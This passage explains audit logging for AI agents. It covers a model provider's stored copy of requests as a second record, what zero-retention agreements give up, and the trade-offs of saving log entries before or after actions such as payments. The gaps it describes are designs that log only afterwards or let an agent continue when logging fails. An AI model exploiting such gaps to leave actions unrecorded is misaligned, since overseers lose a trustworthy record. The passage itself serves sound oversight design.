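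Companies that run agents on another firm's model may already have a second record, kept by that firm, without knowing it. In one set of Dai and colleagues' runs, the model provider's stored copy of every request and reply matched the outside record exactly. A company with a zero-retention agreement gives up this check for privacy, so it would need a second record from another source for actions that matter.

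The timing of the record matters too. *No Decision Without a Record* mentions published designs that save an entry only after the action, or let the agent continue when logging fails. If the computer crashes after the agent sends a payment but before the entry is saved, the log won't show the payment. Saving the entry first avoids this, but the log may then list a payment that never went through. Someone can correct that mistake by checking the entry against the bank's records. An agent that has to wait for its log also stops working whenever the log does, which is reasonable for an agent that sends payments but probably not for one that summarises meetings.
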